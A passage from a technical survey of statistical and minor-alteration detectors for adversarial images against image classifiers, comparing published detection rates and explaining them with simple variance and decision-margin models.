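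Lee and colleagues also trained the detectors on FGSM alone and then tested them on the other attacks. The Mahalanobis detector kept an area of 0.989 for BIM and 0.939 for Carlini-Wagner, but fell to 0.781 for DeepFool. Kernel density dropped to 0.162 for BIM, which is far worse than guessing and means that it usually ranked the adversarial image as less suspicious than the clean one. The confidence score is a likely reason, because a long attack can make the classifier more confident in its error than it is about most clean images.

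### Feature differences in 2025

*Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares an input with a single clean image. The detector picks a random training image with the same label that the classifier gives the input. A small neural network then uses both images' features from the last convolutional layer to predict whether the two match. That network learns from pairs of clean images and pairs with one adversarial image.

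The detector relies on the assumption that clean images with the same label have similar high-level features. An adversarial image of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" has acquired features of a dog but keeps some of the cat's, so it should match a real dog image less closely than another real dog image would. Unlike detectors with autoencoders, this detector can make the comparison without reconstructing the input.

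The evaluation mostly used fixed-budget attacks: FGSM, BIM, two refinements of them that transfer better between networks, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The new detector, which uses a learned comparison and dates from 2025, was clearly more accurate than the Mahalanobis detector and two detectors that alter the input. Its accuracy was only comparable to that of ESRM, which uses features that steganalysts had designed by hand by 2012 and a map added in 2018.

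The difference appeared when Mu and colleagues processed the images before attacking them, either by reducing the resolution or by applying one of six common corruptions, including Gaussian noise, blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The new detector withstood this better than ESRM. Such processing changes the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which ESRM measures, but a blurred image of a dog keeps most of the dog's high-level features. An attacker can easily process images this way, and an ordinary user's cheap camera can degrade them similarly.

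## What do statistical detectors miss, and why?

Statistical detectors flag most images from fixed-budget attacks but miss many from minimum-distance attacks. The faint perturbations from minimum-distance attacks leave a trace in the pixels, but clean photographs differ from one another by far more than that trace.

### Signal and noise

The model below is an illustration with convenient numbers, not a measurement. Suppose that the difference between two neighbouring pixels of a clean photograph has a variance (the mean squared deviation from the average) of 64, so that a typical difference is 8 grey levels. An attack adds noise with a root-mean-square size of $\sigma$ grey levels, independent from pixel to pixel. Each difference involves two pixels, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance after the attack is

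$$64 + 2\sigma^2.$$

The norms that Liu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 correspond to 17.5 grey levels for PGD and 0.75 for Carlini-Wagner. Noise of 17.5 levels adds about 612 to the variance, making it more than ten times as large. Noise of 0.75 levels adds about 1.1, an increase of 1.8%.

Even a 1.8% increase in variance would be enough to detect the attack if the defender knew the variance of the clean image. A variance estimated from $N$ independent, normally distributed differences has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/N}$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 horizontal differences, so the typical error is 0.37%, and the attack raises the variance by nearly five times that. A threshold halfway between the clean and attacked variances would catch more than 99% of attacks, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Differences in real photographs are neither independent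 nor normally distributed, so the true margin is smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has fewer than 3,000 differences, so the typical error is 2.6%, and the attack would be hard to detect even if the defender knew the clean variance.

In practice the defender has only the image that arrives, and clean images differ widely in variance. Suppose that about two thirds of them have a variance between 32 and 128, and that the logarithm of the variance follows a bell curve. An image with the PGD noise then has a higher variance than a randomly chosen clean image more than 99.9% of the time. For the Carlini-Wagner noise the figure is 51%, which is close to chance. Larger images would not help, because the extra pixels would let the defender measure the image's current variance more precisely but not work out what it was before the attack.

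A detector can narrow the spread among clean images by removing more of the image content before it measures, as SRM does with its many predictors. If a detector predicts each pixel as the mean of the pixels on either side, noise of 0.75 levels adds about 0.84 to the variance of the residual. In a smooth area where the clean residual has a variance of 4, this raises the variance by 21%. The faintest perturbation a detector can find therefore depends on how well it predicts clean images, as well as on the attack.

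### Whole grey levels and few pixels

The model treats noise as continuous, but an image file stores only whole grey levels. If an attack changes one value by 0.3 and another by 0.6, rounding removes the first change and enlarges the second to a full level. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) points out that some classifiers are so vulnerable that the perturbation is partly lost in rounding and the image stops being adversarial. DDN is one of the few attacks that avoid this, because it produces whole levels itself.

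After rounding, every value that changes moves by at least one level, so a faint perturbation becomes scattered changes, mostly of one level. SPAM was designed to detect such changes, so rounding gives steganalysis a better chance than the variance alone suggests. Leaving attacked images unrounded can distort experiments, because the detector can then recognise them by fractional values that no ordinary image file would contain.

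Some attacks instead concentrate the perturbation in a few pixels. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) first runs DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes the pixel value with the most influence on the score as far as necessary, or as far as the valid range allows, before moving on to the next. If the image still has its original label because the real boundary curves away, the procedure starts again from the altered image. A simpler version that ignored the valid range fooled VGG-16 on almost all ImageNet images by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but clipping the values to between 0 and 255 cut its success rate to 13%.

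*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that SparseFool changes an average of 0.21% of the pixels in ImageNet images, or about 105 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. SPAM uses differences between adjacent pixels in groups of three. A horizontal group covers four pixels, so 105 scattered changes can affect at most 420 of the roughly 49,500 horizontal groups in a colour channel, which is less than 1%. SPAM and SRM also reduce the influence of rare, large differences, which are nearly all this attack produces.

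### Scores on faint attacks

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) directly compared these detectors on minimum-distance attacks and on PGD in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*. (This is a different group from the one that introduced EAD.) They attacked a 34-layer residual network on ImageNet and VGG-16 on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 object categories. They resized all images to 224 by 224 pixels and assumed an unaware attacker. One attack, labelled only "SF" in their results, is very probably SparseFool, because they list SF as an $L_1$ attack and used Foolbox, a software library that includes SparseFool.

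The table gives the accuracy of three statistical detectors in per cent. Guessing would score 50%.

| Attack | ImageNet: local intrinsic dimensionality | ImageNet: Mahalanobis | ImageNet: SRM | Caltech-256: local intrinsic dimensionality | Caltech-256: Mahalanobis | Caltech-256: SRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.21 | 99.55 | 99.68 | 97.13 | 99.97 | 99.78 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 64.25 | 68.87 | 87.24 | 70.29 | 73.24 | 97.59 |
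| EAD | 60.88 | 68.70 | 74.82 | 71.42 | 74.08 | 83.48 |
| DDN | 61.41 | 68.52 | 65.62 | 69.49 | 74.19 | 78.10 |
| SF | 59.67 | 66.38 | 53.39 | 73.94 | 80.61 | 82.82 |

Every detector caught nearly all PGD examples, even though the attack's perturbation limit was 0.03, less than 8 grey levels. The two feature-based detectors score about the same on each of the other four attacks, between 59% and 69% on ImageNet, probably because all four stop soon after the classifier's answer changes and so leave the features in similar places. SRM works on pixels, where the attacks differ a lot, and its accuracy on ImageNet ranges from 87.24% for Carlini-Wagner to 53.39% for SF, which is close to guessing.

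The Caltech-256 results suggest that faint perturbations can be detected. SRM scored 97.59% on Carlini-Wagner with Caltech-256, about ten points more than with ImageNet. The strength of the attack doesn't explain the gap, since the average $L_2$ norm was 0.146 on Caltech-256 and 0.143 on ImageNet. The two experiments used different photographs and classifiers, and Caltech-256 images may resemble one another more in their fine texture. SRM also scored 82.82% on SF, so it can sometimes detect attacks that change few pixels.

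The exact figures may be unreliable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a norm of 0.143 is a root-mean-square change of about 0.09 grey levels, and rounding would normally erase most of it. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they rounded the attacked images. If they did not, fractional values may have helped SRM detect them.

*Nowhere to Hide* has a second comparison, apparently on CIFAR-10, of three detectors. The first uses natural scene statistics, checking whether pixel values vary around their local average as they do in ordinary photographs. The second combines kernel density with dropout uncertainty, and the third uses local intrinsic dimensionality. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate, in per cent.

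| Attack | Natural scene statistics | Kernel density with uncertainty | Local intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit 8 | 87.6 / 6.6 | 35.0 / 7.3 | 53.0 / 3.8 |
| FGSM, limit 16 | 99.9 / 6.6 | 33.2 / 4.5 | 81.2 / 1.4 |
| BIM, limit 8 | 52.2 / 6.6 | 84.5 / 2.2 | 88.1 / 3.7 |
| BIM, limit 16 | 87.7 / 6.6 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 98.6 / 0.4 |
| PGD, limit 8 | 57.1 / 6.6 | 92.3 / 1.0 | 94.4 / 1.8 |
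| PGD, limit 16 | 93.2 / 6.6 | 99.9 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 0.3 |
| DeepFool | 50.2 / 6.6 | 54.0 / 1.4 | 63.6 / 6.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, first setting | 40.9 / 6.6 | 37.3 / 6.3 | 44.6 / 15.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, second setting | 65.1 / 6.6 | 29.7 / 4.0 | 65.5 / 19.3 |

Detection using natural scene statistics follows the variance model closely. Doubling PGD's limit roughly quadruples the perturbation's energy, and the detection rate rises from 57.1% to 93.2%. Against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the rate falls to between 41% and 65%. Liu and colleagues report a steeper drop for MagNet, which checks how badly a network trained to compress and rebuild clean images reproduces the input. MagNet caught every FGSM image at a limit of 32 but only 3% at a limit of 16, which is still a strong perturbation.

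A feature-based detector can also miss a strong perturbation. Kernel density caught 92.3% of PGD images at a limit of 8 but only 35.0% of FGSM images at the same limit, even though FGSM changes the pixels more. Kernel density measures features, and PGD's many steps push those much further than FGSM's single step does.

Local intrinsic dimensionality caught 65.5% of the Carlini-Wagner images in the second setting, but it also flagged 19.3% of clean images. Its detection rate would be lower with a threshold that kept false alarms at 5%.

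### Better steganalysis

The strongest evidence that faint perturbations leave a trace that detectors can use comes from Bonnet and colleagues. They attacked EfficientNet-b0, a compact network from 2019, on ImageNet photographs and kept all pixel values in the adversarial images as integers. They increased the strength of FGSM and PGD only until the classifier made an error, so both worked as minimum-distance attacks. Their version of PGD limited the perturbation's $L_2$ norm instead of the change per pixel.

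They compared three steganalysis detectors at a false alarm rate of 5%. One used SRM on brightness alone, and another used a version of SRM for colour images. The third, SRNet, is a neural network from 2018 that learns its own filters. Networks of this kind avoid pooling, the usual averaging of adjacent values, because it would cancel much of the noise they are meant to detect. The second column below is calculated from the average norms, and the rest are detection rates in per cent.

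| Attack | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels | SRM | Colour SRM | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.74 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 93.5 |
| PGD | 0.22 | 65.0 | 81.2 | 93.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.25 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 94.5 |
| DDN | 0.48 | 79.5 | 91.9 | 94.8 |

None of the four perturbations is stronger than the 0.75 levels in the model. In the Carlini-Wagner images, at most about 6% of the values can have changed. SRNet still caught 94.5% of these images, and only 5.9% of the PGD attempts fooled both the classifier and SRNet. The older features missed between a fifth and a third of the images, or somewhat fewer with colour. Much of what statistical detectors missed around 2020 was therefore due to the particular features they used, at least on large images and against an attacker unaware of the detector.

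Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce the high SRM scores of the 2019 steganalysis paper. They suspect that their finer attacks or rounding explain their lower scores. The first explanation is plausible, because the weakest FGSM images in the 2019 test had a limit of 2 grey levels, well above the 0.74 here.

The ranking of attacks by how hard they are to detect also changes between studies. With SRM, DDN was much harder to detect than Carlini-Wagner in the 2021 comparison but easier in this one, where DDN's average norm was nearly twice as large. Readers can infer little about an attack's detectability from its name unless they also know the norm.

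### Training on one attack and meeting another

Since a defender rarely knows which attack is coming, Chen and colleagues also trained SRM detectors on each of their five attacks and tested them on the others. Many results were around 50% on both image collections.

The variance model shows how a good detector can drop that far. In the model, clean images have a variance near 64 and PGD images have a variance near 676, so a detector trained on the two might set its threshold halfway, at 370. A Carlini-Wagner image has a variance of 65, which falls well below that. The detector therefore labels every image clean, and because half the test images are clean, its accuracy is 50%. The threshold is only part of the problem with SRM, because its classifier also assigns weights to tens of thousands of features, and weights that suit a few large changes may not suit small changes spread over the whole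 image.

Lee and colleagues had seen a milder loss with Mahalanobis distance, which did clearly worse on DeepFool after training on FGSM. But SRNet, whose scores above came from training on FGSM alone, did slightly better on Carlini-Wagner and DDN than on FGSM itself. The training images probably explain this. FGSM at its lowest successful strength produces faint perturbations, and a detector that learns to recognise those is less affected by a change of attack. If that is right, a defender should train on the faintest perturbations available and give less weight to which attack made them.

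Detection can also drop when the attacked classifier changes. PGD needed larger perturbations against a more robust version of EfficientNet, with an average norm of 112 grey levels instead of 84. SRNet, trained on attacks against the ordinary version, detected 87.5% of the attacks on the robust version, compared with 93.3% on the ordinary one.

### Perturbations that do not resemble noise

High energy makes a perturbation detectable only if the changes look unlike a clean image. Bonnet and colleagues also designed attacks that use methods from steganography to place changes where the image is already irregular and to make neighbouring changes consistent with each other. These perturbations had more energy than before, yet detection rates fell sharply and people still could not see the changes.

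*DualFlow* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) changes an image through a normalizing flow instead of adding noise to its pixels. The flow is a network, trained on clean images, that converts an image into a list of hidden values and can convert the list back exactly. The attack shifts the positions of these values slightly, in a smooth pattern, and converts the result back into an image. It adjusts the shifts until the classifier makes an error. Because a model of clean images produces the final image, the changes tend to follow the structure of the picture and gather around the main object.

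The comparison covers three detectors that use a classifier's features. The third, Res-Flow, replaces the bell curves of the Mahalanobis method with a more flexible distribution. The attacks include stAdv, an earlier attack that moves pixels. The figures are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | FGSM | stAdv | DualFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.73 | 78.95 | 58.42 |
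| Mahalanobis distance | 90.42 | 79.67 | 64.23 |
| Res-Flow | 88.56 | 76.38 | 59.78 |

The results for DualFlow were almost the same on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, at between 57.78% and 63.15%. On ImageNet, DualFlow's largest change to any value averaged 0.164, or about 42 grey levels, which is five times the limit that the paper set for FGSM. The images' resemblance to clean ones evidently matters more than the size of the perturbations. The experiment included no pixel-level detector such as SRM, so it does not show whether DualFlow disturbs the relations between neighbouring pixels. Liu, Jin and colleagues also do not say which attack the detectors were trained on, and this could make a large difference, given the results on mismatched training.

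Adversarial patches replace part of the picture. The changes can be large and visible, but a patch can still have ordinary texture. Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, made patches of 40 by 40 pixels for images of 299 by 299, less than 2% of the area. One network generates each patch, and a second is trained to distinguish the patched image from the original. The training also penalises the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the texture smooth. The patches changed individual pixel values by up to about 200 grey levels and fooled the classifier 99.58% of the time.

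Such a patch can have as much energy as a fixed-budget attack. A root-mean-square change of 50 grey levels gives it an energy of about 185, while an attack limited to 8/255 across the whole image can reach at most 264. But the smoothness penalty directly reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, which SPAM measures. Pixels inside the patch can be as similar to their neighbours as those elsewhere in the image. Only the border needs to stand out, and it crosses at most 160 of the image's roughly 178,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels.

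People do not reliably notice these patches either. In a survey with 102 answer sheets, participants flagged 37% of the images with an inconspicuous patch, 94% of those with an older, more garish kind, and 12% of the unaltered photographs. Bai and colleagues did not test a statistical detector, so the argument about neighbouring pixels remains a prediction. Feature-based detectors may do better, since a patch must change the features a lot to override the rest of the picture.

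Rotating, scaling or warping a photograph can also make a classifier err, and it leaves neighbouring pixels about as similar as they were. Many clean photographs are slightly rotated too. In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) tested a combined detector against five kinds of attack on small ImageNet pictures, and geometric changes were the hardest even for this detector. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.883 for geometric changes, compared with 0.910 for patches and 0.961 for FGSM. They attribute this partly to the changes' resemblance to harmless variation.

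## How can a small change to the input expose an imperceptible perturbation?

A faint perturbation is hard for a statistical detector to find. However, the minimum-distance attack that produced it leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where a small further change can easily move it back and change its label. Most clean images lie further from the boundary and keep their label under the same change. Minor-alteration detectors use this difference, so they don't need to find the perturbation itself.

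### The margin model

Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat, that the image lies at distance $d$ from it, and that pixel values run from 0 to 1. The detector adds independent Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $s$ to every value. Let $u$ be the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. The noise then moves the image towards the boundary by

$$t = \sum_i u_i \eta_i.$$

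The variance of this sum is $s^2 \sum_i u_i^2$, which equals $s^2$ because $u$ has length 1. So $t$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, however many pixels the image has. The label flips if $t$ exceeds $d$, and the probability of that is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-d/s),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

With $s = 0.05$, or about 13 grey levels, the probability of a flip for a clean image with a margin of 0.2 is $\Phi(-4)$, about one in 32,000 draws. For a faint adversarial example with a margin of 0.01, it is $\Phi(-0.2)$, or 42%. A single draw therefore misses the adversarial example 58% of the time, so the probability that at least one of five independent draws exposes it is $1 - 0.58^5$, or about 93%.

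The next table repeats the calculation for other noise levels. The detector flags the input if any of five draws changes the label.

| Noise, $s$ | Adversarial, one draw | Adversarial, five draws | Clean, one draw | Clean, five draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 42% | 93% | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 95% | 2.3% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 96% | 16% | 58% |

Raising the noise above 0.05 barely improves detection and soon makes the false alarm rate too high. The defender wants noise well above the margin of adversarial images and well below that of clean images, so the two margins have to be far apart.

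The noise in this example is much stronger than the perturbation it exposes. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of 0.05 per value has an $L_2$ norm of about 2.8, which is about 17 times the average norm of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations in *Nowhere to Hide*. The clean image keeps its classification because very little of the noise points toward the decision boundary. The alteration is minor in its effect on a clean image's classification, though its energy is high.

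A clean margin of 0.2 is realistic for CIFAR-10. A minimum-distance attack moves a clean image to the decision boundary, so the norm of its perturbation is roughly the image's margin. In *Nowhere to Hide*, these norms averaged 0.164 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.232 for DeepFool. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) estimated margins for both clean and adversarial images with CLEVER, which uses how steeply the classifier's output changes around an image. The average margin was 0.385 for 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, with a wide interval of 0.185 either way, compared with 0.0005 for Carlini-Wagner images and 0.033 for BIM images. FGSM images, at 0.274, hardly differed from clean ones.

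Some clean images are flagged more often than average. One that lies 0.05 from the boundary flips in 16% of single draws at $s = 0.05$, and five draws would flag it 58% of the time. Many false alarms probably come from such images, which the classifier was already unsure about.

### How one alteration can catch more than half

In this model, a single draw can flip at most half of the adversarial images. As $d$ shrinks to zero, the probability of a flip approaches $\Phi(0)$, or 50%, because half of all directions lead deeper into the wrong class. Real tests often do better with one alteration, partly because real boundaries are not flat.

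Suppose the wrong class occupies a corner between two flat boundaries at right angles, and the image sits at the tip. The noise leaves the image on the wrong side of both boundaries in 25% of draws, and the other 75% flip its label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found evidence of such a shape in *The Odds are Odd*. They moved adversarial images in random directions at right angles to the perturbation and averaged the classifier's output. The probability of the original class rose on every side, so the adversarial image sat inside what they call an "adversarial cone", surrounded by the original class. Curvature can also work against the defender if the original class forms the corner instead, because fewer than half of the draws then lead back to it.

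Denoising removes the cap in another way, because it moves the image in a preferred direction. A denoiser pulls an image towards what natural images look like and should take part of the perturbation with it. If it moves the image back towards the boundary by $b$ on average and leaves a random movement of size $s'$, the probability of a flip becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{b-d}{s'}\right).$$

With $d = 0.01$, $b = 0.05$ and $s' = 0.02$, this is 98%. A clean image has no perturbation to remove, so it does not particularly tend to move towards a wrong class, although a denoiser that erases real detail can still mislead the classifier.

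Some detectors add noise to break up the fine pattern of the perturbation, then clean the image with a denoising network such as FFDNet and run the classifier again. They flag the image if its label changes. Denoising lets the defender use stronger noise, which helps against adversarial images that lie further past the decision boundary, without spoiling as many clean images. The only setting is the noise strength, since comparing labels needs no threshold.

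A detector can also exceed 50% by comparing the classifier's numerical outputs, which change even when the label doesn't. For example, if a two-class classifier's logits differ by 40 times the distance to the boundary, its confidence is 60% at a margin of 0.01. Noise that moves the image by 0.05 changes the confidence to 17% or 92%, depending on the direction. At a margin of 0.2, the confidence is 99.97%, and the same movement changes it by at most a fifth of a percentage point. If the detector flags any change of more than 10 points, one draw with $s = 0.05$ catches the adversarial image 83% of the time. The detector falsely flags the clean image 0.2% of the time, more often than if it compared only labels.

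### Noise, fewer colours and smoothing

The simplest test adds Gaussian noise to the input once and compares the results before and after. The defender has to choose the noise level and, if the test compares outputs instead of labels, a threshold. Several later detectors that combine statistical and minor-alteration methods use this test as one of their two parts.

*Feature Squeezing* simplifies the image with fixed operations instead of adding random noise. One operation reduces the number of colour levels. For a depth of $i$ bits, the detector multiplies each value between 0 and 1 by $2^i - 1$, rounds to a whole number and divides by $2^i - 1$. Another smooths the image, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window around it, or with an average over similar patches elsewhere in the image (non-local means). The classifier then runs on the original and on each simplified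 version. For each version, the detector adds up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and those of the original. It flags the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold so that about 5% of clean images exceed it. This step needs no adversarial examples, but the choice of operations still matters a good deal.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it, which removes much of a perturbation that varies sharply from pixel to pixel. Reducing the colours to 4 bits instead rounds each pixel to one of 16 values, spaced 17 grey levels apart. A change from 100 to 101 disappears because both round to 102, but a change from 93 to 94 grows to 17 levels because 93 rounds to 85 and 94 to 102. On average, one in 17 one-level changes grows 17-fold and the others vanish, so the perturbation's total effect stays about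 the same. This suggests that colour reduction exposes a perturbation in photographs more by adding a rounding error of up to 8 levels to every pixel, which acts much like noise, than by erasing the perturbation. But in images of handwritten digits, nearly all pixels are close to black or white, so reducing them to two levels does erase a faint perturbation.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Filter*, remove fine detail instead. They start from the idea that people recognise objects mainly by their coarse structure, while networks also use fine patterns that people ignore, and that imperceptible perturbations act on those patterns. Their filter has three steps:

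1. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. JPEG compression uses the same transform.
2. The filter keeps the coarsest patterns, up to a share $\alpha$ in each direction, and sets the coefficients of the rest to zero. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it keeps 81% of the coefficients.
3. The inverse transform turns the result back into an image.

The detector compares only the two labels, so $\alpha$ is the only setting. Photographs have little energy in their finest patterns, so the filtered version looks almost unchanged. In a test with 50 participants and 30 ImageNet images, people still named the object correctly 96.5% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$, with 64% of the coefficients removed. Filtering affects the classifier more. On CIFAR-10, false alarms rose from 3.0% at $\alpha = 0.9$ to 20.8% at 0.6, while the detection rate fell slightly.

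*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) later compared noise, colour reduction, smoothing and Feature-Filter on ImageNet. The table combines the Carlini-Wagner results from the two studies. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate, in per cent.

| Alteration | CIFAR-10 (2021) | ImageNet (2022) |
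|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | not tested | 98 / 29 |
| Reduction to 4 bits | 89.0 / 2.5 | 100 / 33 |
| Median smoothing | 95.1 / 18.0 | 99 / 12 |
| Non-local means | 92.7 / 3.6 | not tested |
| Feature-Filter, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 98.2 / 3.0 | 98 / 8 |

The high false alarm rates in the ImageNet column have a good deal to do with the threshold. The 2022 study measures the difference between outputs with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

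$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of class $i$ before and after the alteration. It then picks the threshold that maximises the detection rate multiplied by the share of clean images accepted, on training images from three attacks together. Two of these were FGSM and BIM with a limit of 0.1, and their strong perturbations are much harder for such tests to expose. The threshold therefore had to be low. For the reduction to 4 bits it was 0.020, although the divergence averaged 2.602 for Carlini-Wagner images and 0.062 for clean ones. A threshold suited to faint attacks alone could have been much higher and would have spared many clean images.

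Shifting the whole image by one pixel horizontally and one vertically also detected every Carlini-Wagner image, but falsely flagged 9% of clean images. The shift leaves the perturbation intact except at the edge. The attack presumably fits its changes so closely to the network's response at exact pixel positions that moving them by one pixel breaks the fit.

### Repeating the noise

In 2019, Huang, Wang and Wang, in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, turned repeated noise into a complete detector. It adds Gaussian noise to the input $m$ times. Each time, it records the relative loss of confidence in the class $c$ that the classifier originally chose:

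$$r = \frac{F(x)_c - F(x+\eta)_c}{F(x)_c},$$

where $F(x)_c$ is the probability of that class. If the confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.2, $r$ is 0.75. The detector sorts the $m$ values and keeps 17 of their percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th in steps of 5, so that a few extreme draws do not dominate. A support vector machine, trained on clean images and on adversarial ones from one attack, turns the percentiles into a suspicion score. The defender sets the threshold on this score, for example so that 5% of clean images exceed it.

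Huang and colleagues chose their noise level with a version of the margin model. They consider the worst case, in which the boundary runs through the clean image at right angles to the perturbation. The noise then has to undo the perturbation's whole length, $\|\delta\|_2$, and at least one of $m$ draws crosses the boundary with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \Phi(-\|\delta\|_2/s)\right)^m.$$

If each of $m$ independent draws succeeds with probability $1/m$, the chance that at least one succeeds is at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%. For $m = 50$, each draw reaches that probability only if the perturbation is no longer than $2.05s$, which is about 0.1 at $s = 0.05$. In the experiments, detection held steady up to about that length and declined for longer perturbations.

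The worst case is far too pessimistic for an ordinary minimum-distance attack. Carlini-Wagner perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average norm of 0.29, nearly three times the guaranteed length, but the detector caught 98.7% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%. The attack had stopped close to the decision boundary, so the distance back across it was much shorter than the whole perturbation.

That result also depends on a change to the classifier. Huang and colleagues retrained it on noisy images so that clean inputs would keep their labels when the detector added noise. Without retraining, the detection rate for Carlini-Wagner was 77.1%. Retraining lowered accuracy on normal images by 1 to 3 percentage points, and it gives up one advantage of using a detector, which is leaving the classifier unchanged. The detector depended less on which attack it was trained on, and still caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner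 images after training on BIM instead.

On ImageNet without retraining, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.869 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.910 for DeepFool. Feature squeezing, with the best single operation for each attack, scored 0.827 and 0.898. Both methods did better on CIFAR-10 and were nearly perfect on handwritten digits.

### The direction of the response

The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues also adds noise many times, but it asks which class gains from the noise. Let $y$ be the class that the classifier chose and $z$ any other class. Their log-odds are the difference between the two logits, $f_{y,z}(x) = Z(x)_z - Z(x)_y$. The test measures how much noise changes this difference:

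$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x).$$

Some pairs of classes are easy to confuse, so a change that is normal for cats and dogs may be remarkable for cats and lorries. The test therefore subtracts the mean change $\mu_{y,z}$ for clean images of class $y$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$. Averaging over many draws gives a score $\bar g_{y,z}(x)$. Each pair has its own threshold $\tau_{y,z}$, which the defender sets to catch as many adversarial images as possible while keeping false alarms below a limit such as 1%. The test flags the input if

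$$\max_{z \ne y}\left(\bar g_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}\right) \ge 0.$$

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label an image of a cat as "dog". Adding noise to clean dog images might raise the cat logit relative to the dog logit by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Adding noise to the altered cat image might raise it by 2.5. That is five standard deviations above the mean, so the test flags the image even if "dog" remains the top answer.

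This sensitivity matters because noise often fails to restore the original label. Roth and colleagues tested mainly PGD, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. As they added noise to the PGD images, the probability of the original class grew faster than that of any other class, but on average it never became the highest. A test that compares only labels would therefore miss many of these images. The log-odds test caught 99.1% of them on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, at a false alarm rate of 0.2%. On ImageNet it caught at least 99.6% with each of five networks, at false alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. Against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, it caught 91.6% at a false alarm rate of 4.8%. Attackers who knew about the test later defeated it.

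The margin model cannot explain the PGD results. Roth and colleagues used DeepFool to measure the distance to the nearest boundary and found that PGD images were slightly further away than clean ones, with averages of 0.37 and 0.27. The PGD images were detectable because they responded to noise in a consistent direction. Adversarial images lie much closer to their own originals than to any other image, at less than a tenth of the distance in this experiment, and noise tends to weaken the perturbation's effect and restore the original class.

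This appears to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that the margin for BIM images was less than a tenth of the margin for clean ones, even though BIM is almost the same attack as PGD. The two groups used different networks and attack settings, which may account for much of the gap. They also measured the margin differently. DeepFool searches for a path to the boundary, while CLEVER infers a distance from the steepest slopes near the image, so an image with steep slopes around it gets a low score even if the boundary is some way off. A small margin is a safe assumption for minimum-distance attacks, but for fixed-budget attacks the margin depends on how far past the boundary the attack went.

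### Attacking the input again

An attack computes the one important direction, which random noise would hit only by luck. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how hard it is to attack the input a second time. CLEVER would give the margin more directly, but it took them about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card.

Zhao and colleagues' detector runs an iterative attack on the input, stops when the label changes, and counts the steps. A low count means the input was close to the decision boundary. FGSM always takes one step, so the detector instead uses BIM, a version of BIM that limits the $L_2$ norm, JSMA (an attack that repeatedly alters the most influential pixels), or an attack that sees only the classifier's labels. Zhao and colleagues offer two ways to decide whether to flag an input. In the first, the detector finds the 100 known inputs with the most similar counts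 and flags the new input if most of them are adversarial. The second needs only clean images and flags an input if its count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the clean average. This gives a false alarm rate of about 10% if the counts, after rescaling, follow a bell curve.

On ImageNet, BIM needed an average of one step to change the label of an adversarial image and four for a clean one. With a threshold of two steps, the detector caught 95.2% of adversarial images and flagged 10.4% of clean ones. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where adversarial images took an average of 14 steps and clean ones 65, but the results were worse. The detector caught 93.0% of adversarial images and flagged about a quarter of clean ones, a false-alarm rate that Zhao and colleagues had chosen to match an earlier detector. Step counts for clean and adversarial images can evidently overlap a lot even when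 their averages are this far apart.

Detection also depends on the classifier's accuracy. With a CIFAR-10 network that was only 80.3% accurate, the area under the ROC curve was 0.998 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.712 for FGSM. A better network raised the FGSM figure to 0.899. Zhao and colleagues explain that with a poor classifier, clean images are easy to attack too, which removes the difference the detector relies on.

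### Sliding masks and neuron outputs

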